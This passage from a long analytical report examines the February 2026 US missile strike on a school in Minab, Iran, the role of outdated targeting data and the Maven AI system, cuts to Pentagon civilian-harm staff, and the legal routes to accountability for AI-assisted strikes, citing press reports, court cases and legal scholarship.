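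Hegseth's commanders had advised against the cuts. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel, 2026), the ProPublica reporter Megan Rose, who had seen a poll of top commanders, said they all opposed cutting the programme when offered a 65 per cent staff cut, a small central office or complete closure. Military officials also told the inspector general that the cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that striking misidentified targets wastes munitions.

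Officials and lawmakers disagree over whether the Pentagon is breaking the law. In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with Instruction 3000.17, the policy that the 2019 act requires. Responding to a draft of the report, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had said the Pentagon was complying because it had appointed the senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the statutes assign duties to both the official and the centre. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm". A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the inspector general's report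 a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026).

Colby's reading is hard to reconcile with a law that lists the centre's tasks, because an office could keep a few full-time employees and perform none of those tasks. But the inspector general can only recommend changes, and its request for a plan to comply with both statutes was still unresolved when it published the report.

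### The case for fewer restrictions in a large war

The administration has mostly defended the cuts on grounds of efficiency and priorities. Colby wrote that the centre and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". One Army official described the centre's reorganisation as streamlining. Hegseth gave a similar reason for cutting about 78,000 civilian jobs across the Pentagon in 2025. Congress's audit office later found that the Pentagon had not assessed the effects of those job cuts, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

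Deptula makes a more substantial argument, but it concerns targeting restrictions, not the staff cuts. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, because some strikes required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He also says restrictive rules once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. In a war with China, he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, many far from civilians, such as a senior missile commander in a deep bunker rather than in a car on a crowded street.

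He is probably right that a four-star general can't review every strike in such a war. The law of armed conflict doesn't require such review, or certainty that a strike will cause no civilian harm. His argument is weaker against no-strike lists and maps of civilian life, because staff can prepare them before a war and use them for thousands of targets. The case of the missile commander's bunker is also a poor guide to whether to strike a building in an Iranian town. The 2022 action plan says it can be scaled up for a large conflict. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that relying on speed greatly increases the risk to civilians, which suggests preparation matters more in a fast war.

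### More nominations and fewer specialists

The older procedures are still formally in place. In August 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still listed a five-day course for analysts who estimate collateral damage, based on a July 2024 edition of the instruction. The published staffing figures cover only civilian-harm specialists, not these analysts or the lawyers in targeting cells. A target nominated by Maven may therefore still get the same legal review and damage estimate as before, but with less information about nearby civilians. Just Security argues that without the mapping teams, commanders are more likely to rely on incomplete or outdated data, the kind of error under investigation after the Minab strike.

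Even Central Command's old team of ten could not have examined every target struck on the first day. The team could have helped more by correcting maps and lists in the months before the war, and one person can correct far fewer than ten can. Just Security's article on military AI argues that human control over AI depends on this kind of work. It says the Pentagon should test whether targeting tools can detect civilians and protected buildings, as well as whether they are technically accurate.

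The shortage also affects what happens after a strike. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators that Central Command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing them, and that only the Minab report matched an American strike. According to Just Security, his answer contradicts other reporting on civilian harm in Iran, and the review did not follow the Pentagon's own procedures.

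By the end of August the Pentagon was exploring a partial restoration of the programme. It has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm, and has scrapped the planned database of harm records, according to The Intercept. An assistant could sort hundreds of reports faster than one person can. But if it looks up a damaged building in the same database the planners used, and that database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, the assistant could report that no civilian site was hit.

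## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The military's targeting data still labelled the building as part of the naval base next door, although it had stopped being part of the base about ten years earlier. The strike has produced more public evidence than any other strike of the war about how a wrong target got through review.

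### The missiles and the death toll

According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were present. Most were girls aged 7 to 12. It says that after the first missile hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and that the second missile hit that room.

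Bloomberg counted two Tomahawk missiles in an investigation published in September, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The only survivors Erfan mentions are a few children whom rescuers pulled from the prayer room. The number and timing of the missiles matter legally because a long enough gap between them would have given someone a chance to call off the next one.

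The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of one hitting the base beside the school, and concluded from satellite images and other footage that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time. President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that his claim came from an early, short-lived US assessment that the missile looked Iranian.

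The death tolls differ, and most of them come from Iran. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, cite state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 people in all. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, most of them children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths among children and adults combined, with more than 100 of the dead under 12. Bloomberg reported lower figures of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

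For *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch researchers reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets. This supports the claim that many children died, but it can't establish the total.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. The New York Times found that a fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers also came down, the building gained three entrances for the public, and someone marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. Bloomberg found that the separation was complete by 2017 at the latest, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed the painted walls and a football pitch. The base, less than 100 yards away, stayed in use.

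The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the military's target data, still labelled the school building as military when it passed the file to Central Command. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that officers there used this data to create the coordinates for the strike. The military therefore seems to have aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it with a missile meant for the base.

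At least one American analyst had noticed the change and, according to Bloomberg, recorded it in 2019 in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, age alone can't explain the error, because a 2019 picture should have shown the fence and sports field. Perhaps reviewers looked only for damage or new construction, or trusted the old label and never examined the picture closely.

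Central Command was supposed to catch this kind of problem. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose specialists can compare pictures from different years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* found it unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison. Without one, Semafor argues, reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the site was military.

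### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN, citing three sources, reported on 7 July that senior commanders had approved the targets despite receiving messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*).

*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a retelling for China's Xinhua news agency, reports that the warnings were in two target databases, the older Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Both indicated that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. But Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly just before the war and in its first weeks.

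Staff were short of time, so they first updated "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most immediate threat to American forces. Many "low-tier" entries, including the school, were still out of date when the bombing started, and some relied on ten-year-old information. CNN also described satellite pictures from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, that showed people playing in the schoolyard.

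Cohen wrote in a second CNN report on 16 July, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

These serious claims come from anonymous sources and are narrower than some headlines suggest. In the published accounts, commanders were warned that the information was old, not that one of the buildings was a school. It is also unclear whether the approving commander saw a warning attached to the Minab entry or only a general notice about the Iranian list. A general notice covering hundreds of targets would not have shown which entry was wrong, but it would have shown that the list needed checking.

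### What staff expected Maven to catch

Bloomberg's September report, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, added that some Central Command staff mistakenly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. Maven did not flag the file on Minab. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, also describes the 2019 record and the staff's expectation.

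Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first statement may well be accurate about how Palantir and its customer divided the work, but it does not show what Central Command's staff believed, or whether Palantir or the Pentagon had given them reason to believe it.

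The reporting describes three separate faults:

- **The data was wrong.** If someone had entered the 2019 finding in the main database, planners would probably never have received a military label for the school.
- **Nobody checked it adequately.** A current satellite image could have exposed the wrong label, with or without AI.
- **Some staff misunderstood the software.** They may have taken the absence of a warning in Maven as a sign that the file was sound.

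The third fault could help explain the second, but the CNN and Bloomberg accounts are not fully consistent. If the databases already contained warnings, the staff who expected Maven to flag old data may not have seen them. Perhaps the warnings reached senior officers but did not appear on the screens where staff built the target list. If the senior officers knew the data was old and went ahead, another alert from Maven might not have changed their decision.

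The cuts to civilian-harm staff made a check less likely, and Bloomberg found that no such specialist had reviewed the site.

The New York Times reported in March that officials considered new technology unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Bloomberg's later account is compatible with this, since relying too much on Maven is a human error. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than his article, which lists overreliance on AI among several causes. Just Security had earlier raised the possibility that if Maven took in the DIA's old label without checking it, the software didn't create the error but may have made it look more trustworthy.

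### Whether Claude contributed to the error

No published evidence ties Claude to the error. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was still unclear whether any AI had contributed.

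The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them. The Washington Post's sources had credited Maven and Claude jointly with hundreds of targets. The school's label also came from an existing DIA record, so planners did not need a language model to find it.

This doesn't prove that Claude had no part. For instance, a model could have summarised the Minab file and left out a note about the age of the data. The Pentagon could check this if it kept the prompts and outputs from the planning, but it hasn't said whether it kept them.

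### What the Pentagon has admitted

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the military was probably responsible, according to Bloomberg. Cohen reports that within a week the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit. These stages indicated that the United States had struck the school.

In the third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered this stage, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. One source linked this to a DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites the previous year, which had contradicted Trump's claims of success and angered the White House. A US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies that might have been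 at fault should not review themselves. That concern is reasonable, but another source said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

Members of Congress said a general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. On 19 May Admiral Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the US official told CNN that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Trump told Fox News "I don't think there can be a conclusive report" when asked whether he would release the findings.

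By 22 September the Pentagon had not published the investigation or officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The closest thing to an admission was Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Just Security argues that the law requires a thorough, independent and public investigation. The rules it cites clearly support a duty to investigate credible allegations, and the Pentagon's own manual and instructions impose one too. They give less support for a duty to publish. The delay also does practical harm. CNN's sources said Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, so commanders still bombing Iran could not learn from them.

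### The case that it was a lawful mistake

If the rule of distinction requires a target to actually be military, the strike on a working school was unlawful regardless of what anyone believed. The United States interprets the rule to allow for reasonable mistakes. Under that interpretation, the dispute is about whether officers could reasonably rely on the database and whether they did everything feasible to verify the target. The proportionality rule adds little, because any casualty estimate would have relied on the same wrong label.

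Central Command's officers have a respectable defense. The agency responsible for such data gave them the label, the building had once been military, and a naval base stood beside it. A military lawyer reading the same file would have found nothing obviously wrong. Staff had more than 1,000 targets to prepare, and it made sense to check missile launchers first because they could move and fire within hours.

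The warnings don't by themselves defeat this case. Old information can still be correct, since a building can remain a barracks for ten years. The legal test is what commanders could reasonably have known, and no published account shows that anyone who approved the strike knew there was a school at the coordinates.

### The case that it was a breach

The strongest evidence for a breach is that the site appears to have been easy to check. The school was at a fixed location that the United States could observe, its conversion was visible in commercial satellite images, and it had been online for years. Just Security finds the use of such old data hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. CNN later reported the warnings, which strengthen the case.

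Checking missile launchers first also does not explain why commanders struck the low-tier targets without checking them. They could have left those buildings off the first day's list until an analyst had looked at a recent picture. Even if surprise required them to attack the base at once, they could have spared the one building with its own street entrances.

The military also knew that outdated target data could lead to deadly mistakes. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times notes that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as staff were spread thin.

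Staff could reasonably rely on Maven to find the problem only if they had good grounds to think it could. A training manual that described such alerts, supported by tests, would help justify that reliance, but a general impression that the software was clever would not, especially if the databases already contained warnings that the data needed updating.

On the reported facts, the case for a breach is stronger, even under the American reading. Commanders reportedly knew that the information was old and could easily have waited. But the reports rely heavily on anonymous officials, and several facts that could change this conclusion are still secret.

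| What investigators need to establish | What would suggest a breach | What would suggest a lawful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the Minab entry had its own warning | The approving commander saw it and ordered no new check | No warning reached the people working on the target |
| Whether anyone sought a current image | Nobody asked, although one was available | Staff asked, but no usable image arrived in time |
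| Why staff expected Maven to flag old data | They assumed that it would | Training and test results gave them good reason to |
| How far apart the missiles landed | Someone saw that the target was a school and could have stopped the next missile | The missiles landed too close together for anyone to react |

A commander probably could not have found the 2019 note in an unconnected system, so missing it may not have been that commander's fault. It is harder for the United States as a whole to claim it didn't know, because its own analyst wrote the note and the Pentagon decided which systems to connect.

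Even an honest mistake can breach the law if a feasible check would have prevented it, so officially labeling a strike a "mistake" doesn't settle whether it was lawful. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and with the 2021 strike in Kabul. The United States called the 2015 strike a "tragic incident" and the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake".

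The UN's human rights chief and several of its special rapporteurs have called for an independent investigation, which is the UN's best-documented response. Erfan writes that the UN also thinks the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. That second-hand claim needs caution, because a war crime of this kind normally requires intent and the reported evidence suggests the strike was an error.

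### What Central Command changed afterwards

Central Command responded by using more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven system, The Yeshiva World reports, citing Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source information about civilian activity and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

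Erfan treats the new features as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The features don't prove that Maven was defective before, since a company can add a safeguard it never promised. But they make future mistakes harder to excuse, because they make checks against public information more feasible.

The changes might well have caught the error at Minab, because the school was easy to find in public sources. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a school and nobody changes the official entry, the warning could be as isolated as the analyst's note from 2019. Planners using another system, or working on a later campaign, would then get the old label.

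An alert also helps only if someone with authority acts on it. Commanders reportedly had warnings in February and went ahead, so the stricter refresh procedures may matter more than the new software, provided they stop a strike until someone has done the check. It is not public whether they do, or whether a commander in a hurry can waive them. Staff who know that Maven looks for inconsistencies may be more inclined to trust a target it does not flag. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by testing how many known schools and clinics Maven misses and giving the results to the people who approve strikes.

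## Who can be held responsible when an AI-assisted strike goes wrong

Central Command's changes to Maven may prevent another strike like the one on Minab, but they don't determine who is responsible for that strike. Just Security notes that commanders, other individuals and states all remain responsible under existing law when a force uses AI. In practice, very few people face a court after a mistaken strike. Most of the reasons predate AI, though software makes some of them worse.

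### What the War Crimes Act covers

The current text of the War Crimes Act of 1996, printed in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lets federal courts try war crimes committed anywhere in the world if the accused or the victim is American, or if the accused is in the United States. The sentence can be life in prison, or death if a victim died.

Only the Justice Department can bring a case under the War Crimes Act, and a family in Minab can't make it do so. Since January 2023, the attorney general, the deputy attorney general or an assistant attorney general has also had to certify in writing that the prosecution is in the public interest. The department first used the Act in December 2023, 27 years after Congress passed it, to charge soldiers on Russia's side of the war in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service describes the case in *The First Prosecution Under the War Crimes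 Act*.

The War Crimes Act criminalizes only some violations of the law of armed conflict. It takes its list of crimes from treaties, and a mistaken air strike doesn't fit that list well. The list includes grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but those mostly concern people already in enemy hands, such as prisoners. Additional Protocol I made some attacks on civilians grave breaches too, but the Act covers only protocols that the United States has joined, and the United States hasn't joined that one.

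The list also includes conduct prohibited by four articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a set of rules on land warfare. In *The Iranian School Strike*, law professor Rona (2026) argues that this part of the Act covers Minab. Article 27 requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, hospitals and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The article doesn't mention schools, but Rona thinks a school fits the description. He concludes that failing to take adequate precautions against such a mistake is a war crime under American law.

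No American court seems to have ruled on this argument, and a defence lawyer would have good answers to it. Courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and a jury couldn't tell from "all necessary steps" how little checking is criminal. Rona himself reports that the countries that wrote the International Criminal Court's statute left out failures to take precautions because they thought the standards too vague for criminal punishment.

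Rona sees no prospect of an investigation under the present administration. A later administration could still prosecute, because federal crimes punishable by death have no time limit. A presidential pardon would prevent this.

### Why an honest mistake is seldom a crime

An officer who attacks a student dormitory because Maven labelled it a barracks does not intend to attack civilians. If prosecutors had to prove that intent, the case would fail. Maven's output would help the defence by showing why the officer believed the building was a barracks.

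Suppose the officer also knew that one in five old labels in that database were wrong, and approved the strike without opening a recent satellite image that was available. A prosecutor could call this reckless, meaning the officer knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is disputed.

Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites the ICRC's study of customary law, which treats both intentional and reckless acts as "wilful". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in *Galić*, and W.J. Fenrick, a former prosecutor there, said the term covered "a high degree of recklessness". In April, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States, including Michael Schmitt, said the Minab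 attack could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

The US military generally reads "willfully" to mean deliberately, and Kumar acknowledges that scholars disagree. *Galić* also differs greatly from a case about a bad database entry, since it concerned a nearly two-year campaign of shelling and sniping against the people of Sarajevo.

The best argument for punishing recklessness is that requiring proof of intent gives commanders a reason not to check their targets. But every commander of a large campaign knowingly accepts some risk of error, and that knowledge alone shouldn't make every mistake a crime. A workable rule would probably have to punish only commanders who ignored a specific warning or skipped an easy check on a particular group of targets.

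Even that rule would treat an officer with complete faith in Maven as less reckless than a colleague who doubts it and approves the target anyway, because recklessness depends on what the person knew. Training staff about automation bias should reduce mistakes, but it would also make the remaining ones easier to prosecute, because staff could no longer claim they were unaware of the risk.

### Courts martial and command responsibility

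American troops usually face charges under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law. It has no list of war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder and manslaughter. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer quoted by Kumar, says applying these offences to targeting decisions is like forcing "a square peg through a round hole", though he is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful.

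Dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge, because negligence can be enough. Prosecutors must show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. If an order required every reviewer to look at an image less than 90 days old, and a reviewer approved the dormitory as a target without doing so, the charge would be fairly easy to prove. It would be much harder if the order only told reviewers to use appropriate judgment. The Pentagon's vague rules on human review therefore make reviewers harder to prosecute.

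Commanders or military prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. A commander can also choose a reprimand, retraining or removal from a post, none of which requires a trial.

Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates only if the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule therefore requires a subordinate who committed a crime. If a general's staff relied too much on software, but the analyst and the approving officer made an honest mistake, the general isn't guilty under this rule. Maven can't count as the guilty subordinate, because software can't commit a war crime.

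The general could still be liable for their own decisions, such as ordering strikes on targets that staff had not re-checked. The War Crimes Act doesn't mention command responsibility, and military law doesn't formally include it either. Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham propose adding it, along with a list of specific war crimes, in *Strengthening American War Crimes Accountability*.

Rona thinks that the people who set policy are more legally exposed than those who fired the missiles. The crew could be guilty only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were plainly so, and an order to strike coordinates beside a naval base wouldn't look unlawful to them. Rona argues that Hegseth's criticism of "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence against him, but prosecutors would have to show that his remarks led to changes in the rules and that those changes led to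 the strike. No public evidence has shown this so far.

### What happened after Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier strikes show how the military treats such mistakes. As far as is publicly known, people made both mistakes without AI, although Just Security suggests an algorithm might have had a role in the Kabul strike.

In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. They had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and blamed human error, faulty procedures and equipment, fatigue and the high pace of operations, according to Central Command's summary, *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken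 the law of armed conflict, but the investigation did not find a war crime, because nobody knew that the building they hit was a hospital.

Investigators identified 16 people for possible discipline, including a general. The penalties included suspension, removal from command, reprimands and retraining. The military paid condolences to more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Courthouse News reported that John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong".

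After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, nobody received even a reprimand. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a child was visible on the surveillance video minutes before the strike, but that the inspector general thought analysts could easily have missed the child. The two generals who reviewed his findings did not recommend punishing anyone. Baldor's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their proposals for better procedures.

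The Kabul findings are probably a better guide than Kunduz to a mistake involving Maven. At Kunduz, investigators identified an aircrew and a ground commander who had confused two buildings. In Kabul, many people contributed to the mistake, and no single contribution looked serious enough to punish. A target that passes through Maven has even more contributors, including whoever last updated the database, the engineers who decided which warnings to display, and the company that trained the model. Rona argues that spreading responsibility is dangerous in itself, because people who don't expect to answer for a mistake have less reason to prevent it.

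The Minab inquiry also began as a fact-finding investigation ordered by a commander. It can recommend further action but can't convict anyone. An unnamed official told NPR that it would establish "how this mistake happened", and Kumar doubts that the investigators will ask whether anyone committed a crime.

### Claims against the United States in international courts

The United States owes reparation for an unlawful strike by its forces, whatever tool they used. Nobody has to prove criminal intent, and the government can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its own forces chose to rely on it. Kumar says reparation includes compensation and rehabilitation for victims, as well as prosecution where appropriate.

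Few courts can hold a country responsible for an unlawful strike. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, needs the consent of both sides. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued, relying partly on civil aviation treaties, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. No similar treaty clearly covers a strike on a school. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it was ending a friendship treaty that Iran had used to bring other cases.

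The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, but normally only if the accused is a citizen of a member state or the crime took place in one. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's authority over events on its territory, but it doesn't appear to have done so, and accepting would expose its own forces to prosecution too. The UN Security Council could refer the war to the court, but the United States could veto that. Even with jurisdiction, the prosecutor would have to prove an intentional attack on civilians.

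Courts in other countries are a more realistic risk for individual officers. Some countries can try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, and Rona warns that Americans involved in the Minab strike could face arrest if they travel. A foreign prosecutor would still have to prove the officer's state of mind, probably without access to the American files.

### Suing the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence by its employees, but its exceptions rule out almost any claim over a foreign air strike. The combatant-activities exception bars claims for harm arising from the military's fighting in wartime. Another exception bars any claim that arises in a foreign country, so a family from Minab would lose even if it could show that the strike was not a combatant activity.

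A claim that avoided both exceptions would still face the political question doctrine, under which courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners said the intelligence was wrong and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, *El-Shifa v. United States*, because judging it would have meant second-guessing the decision to attack. Courts would probably dismiss a lawsuit over faulty intelligence from a language model for the same reason.

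In practice, families depend on voluntary payments. The Pentagon makes these without admitting fault, and it can also decide to pay nothing.

### Suing Palantir or the maker of a model

Contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity, but for years some courts gave them something close to it in war zones. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the appeals court in Washington threw out claims by Iraqis who said contractors had abused them at Abu Ghraib prison. It held that federal law blocked suits against a contractor integrated into combat activities under military command. Under that rule, Palantir would have had a strong defence in any case about Maven.

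The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on 22 April 2026. In 2016 an Afghan employed on an American base, who was working for the Taliban, killed five people with a suicide bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly wounded in the attack, sued the contractor Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The court voted six to three to let the suit continue, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about. Federal law protects a contractor only when the challenged action was the military's own decision. According to an August 2026 summary by the Congressional Research Service, the ruling also overturned the *Saleh* test.

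For equipment, the court relied on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a military helicopter. A manufacturer has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned of the dangers it knew about. The defence generally doesn't apply to a stock model or to a defect the specifications didn't address.

Suppose Palantir's contract required Maven to warn users about any target image more than 90 days old. A software update breaks the warning, and an officer then approves a strike based on a seven-year-old image. Palantir would have failed to deliver what the military ordered, so *Hencely* should allow a suit. But if Central Command had told Palantir to switch the warnings off, the military would have made that decision, and the suit would probably fail. After Minab, Palantir denied that it was responsible for finding deficiencies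 in the intelligence. Whether it was responsible depends largely on its contract, which the public hasn't seen.

A general-purpose language model looks more like a stock product than a helicopter built to the military's design. If Claude left a caveat out of a summary, the Pentagon's specifications probably didn't cover that fault, so Anthropic might not have the *Boyle* defence. Anthropic would be better protected if the Pentagon had customised the model and approved that version in detail.

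*Hencely* removes only one obstacle to such a lawsuit. Hencely, an American soldier, sued over poor supervision on a base, whereas a family from Minab would be suing over a strike that an American commander ordered. Palantir and Anthropic would argue that this order, not the software, caused the deaths. The family would have to show that the company owed a duty to people on the other side of a war, and a court might also have to decide whether Iranian law applied. The government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep out evidence the case depended on.

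The dissenting judges, led by Samuel Alito, objected that such trials would let juries second-guess military decisions and force commanders to testify. That objection is much stronger for targeting than for supervising a base worker. Congress could settle the question by law, and has already protected contractors that tested atomic weapons. Meanwhile, contractors are likely to reconsider their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

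### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and the missing record

All these routes depend on knowing what the software showed and what people did with it. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for the strikes.

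In January 2025 the Pentagon sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence that didn't explain the strike. His brother told reporters that the family had received no payment from the US military. Airwars and The Independent published their joint investigation in March 2026, including Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A Central Command spokesperson first told them there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in targeting the strike, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes Moore had described.

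Airwars says these answers appear to contradict each other. Both could be true if nobody recorded whether Maven had proposed the car, but that would make fault even harder to prove. Moore's statement was about the strikes as a whole, so it doesn't show that Maven picked this car. Al-Rawi's status as a civilian is also not completely settled. Most sources said he didn't belong to an armed group, but one listed him among a militia's "martyrs", so Airwars counts him only in its highest estimate of civilian deaths.

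The missing record could change the legal answer. If Maven correctly identified a militia's car and al-Rawi stepped out of his house too late for anyone to see him, his death may have been lawful. If it mislabelled a neighbour's car and an analyst accepted the label at a glance, someone probably failed to verify the target. A condolence letter is consistent with either account. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target.

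Keeping better records seems feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, according to its former director. But a notice on a report doesn't show what a reviewer saw after Maven had combined that report with others. A useful log would include the model version, the request, the data the model retrieved and its exact output. It would also record which sources the reviewer opened and for how long, and who approved the target.

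In the example of the broken Maven warning, investigators could use such a log to find out whether the update had failed, a commander had switched the warnings off, or an officer had seen one and dismissed it in four seconds. They couldn't tell from the log why a language model wrote a misleading summary, so they would also need to keep the model and test it again. That could be difficult with Claude, because the Pentagon ordered its removal a week after the war began.

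Victims might never see a classified log, but a military investigator or a court could. Just Security wants Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms contributed to civilian harm, and several bills would require records. Such records could also clear an officer who opened the latest image, called the analyst and still made a reasonable mistake. Without a log, that officer would have to remember one building among the hundreds of targets approved that week.

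## Contract terms: Anthropic's two restrictions and "any lawful use"

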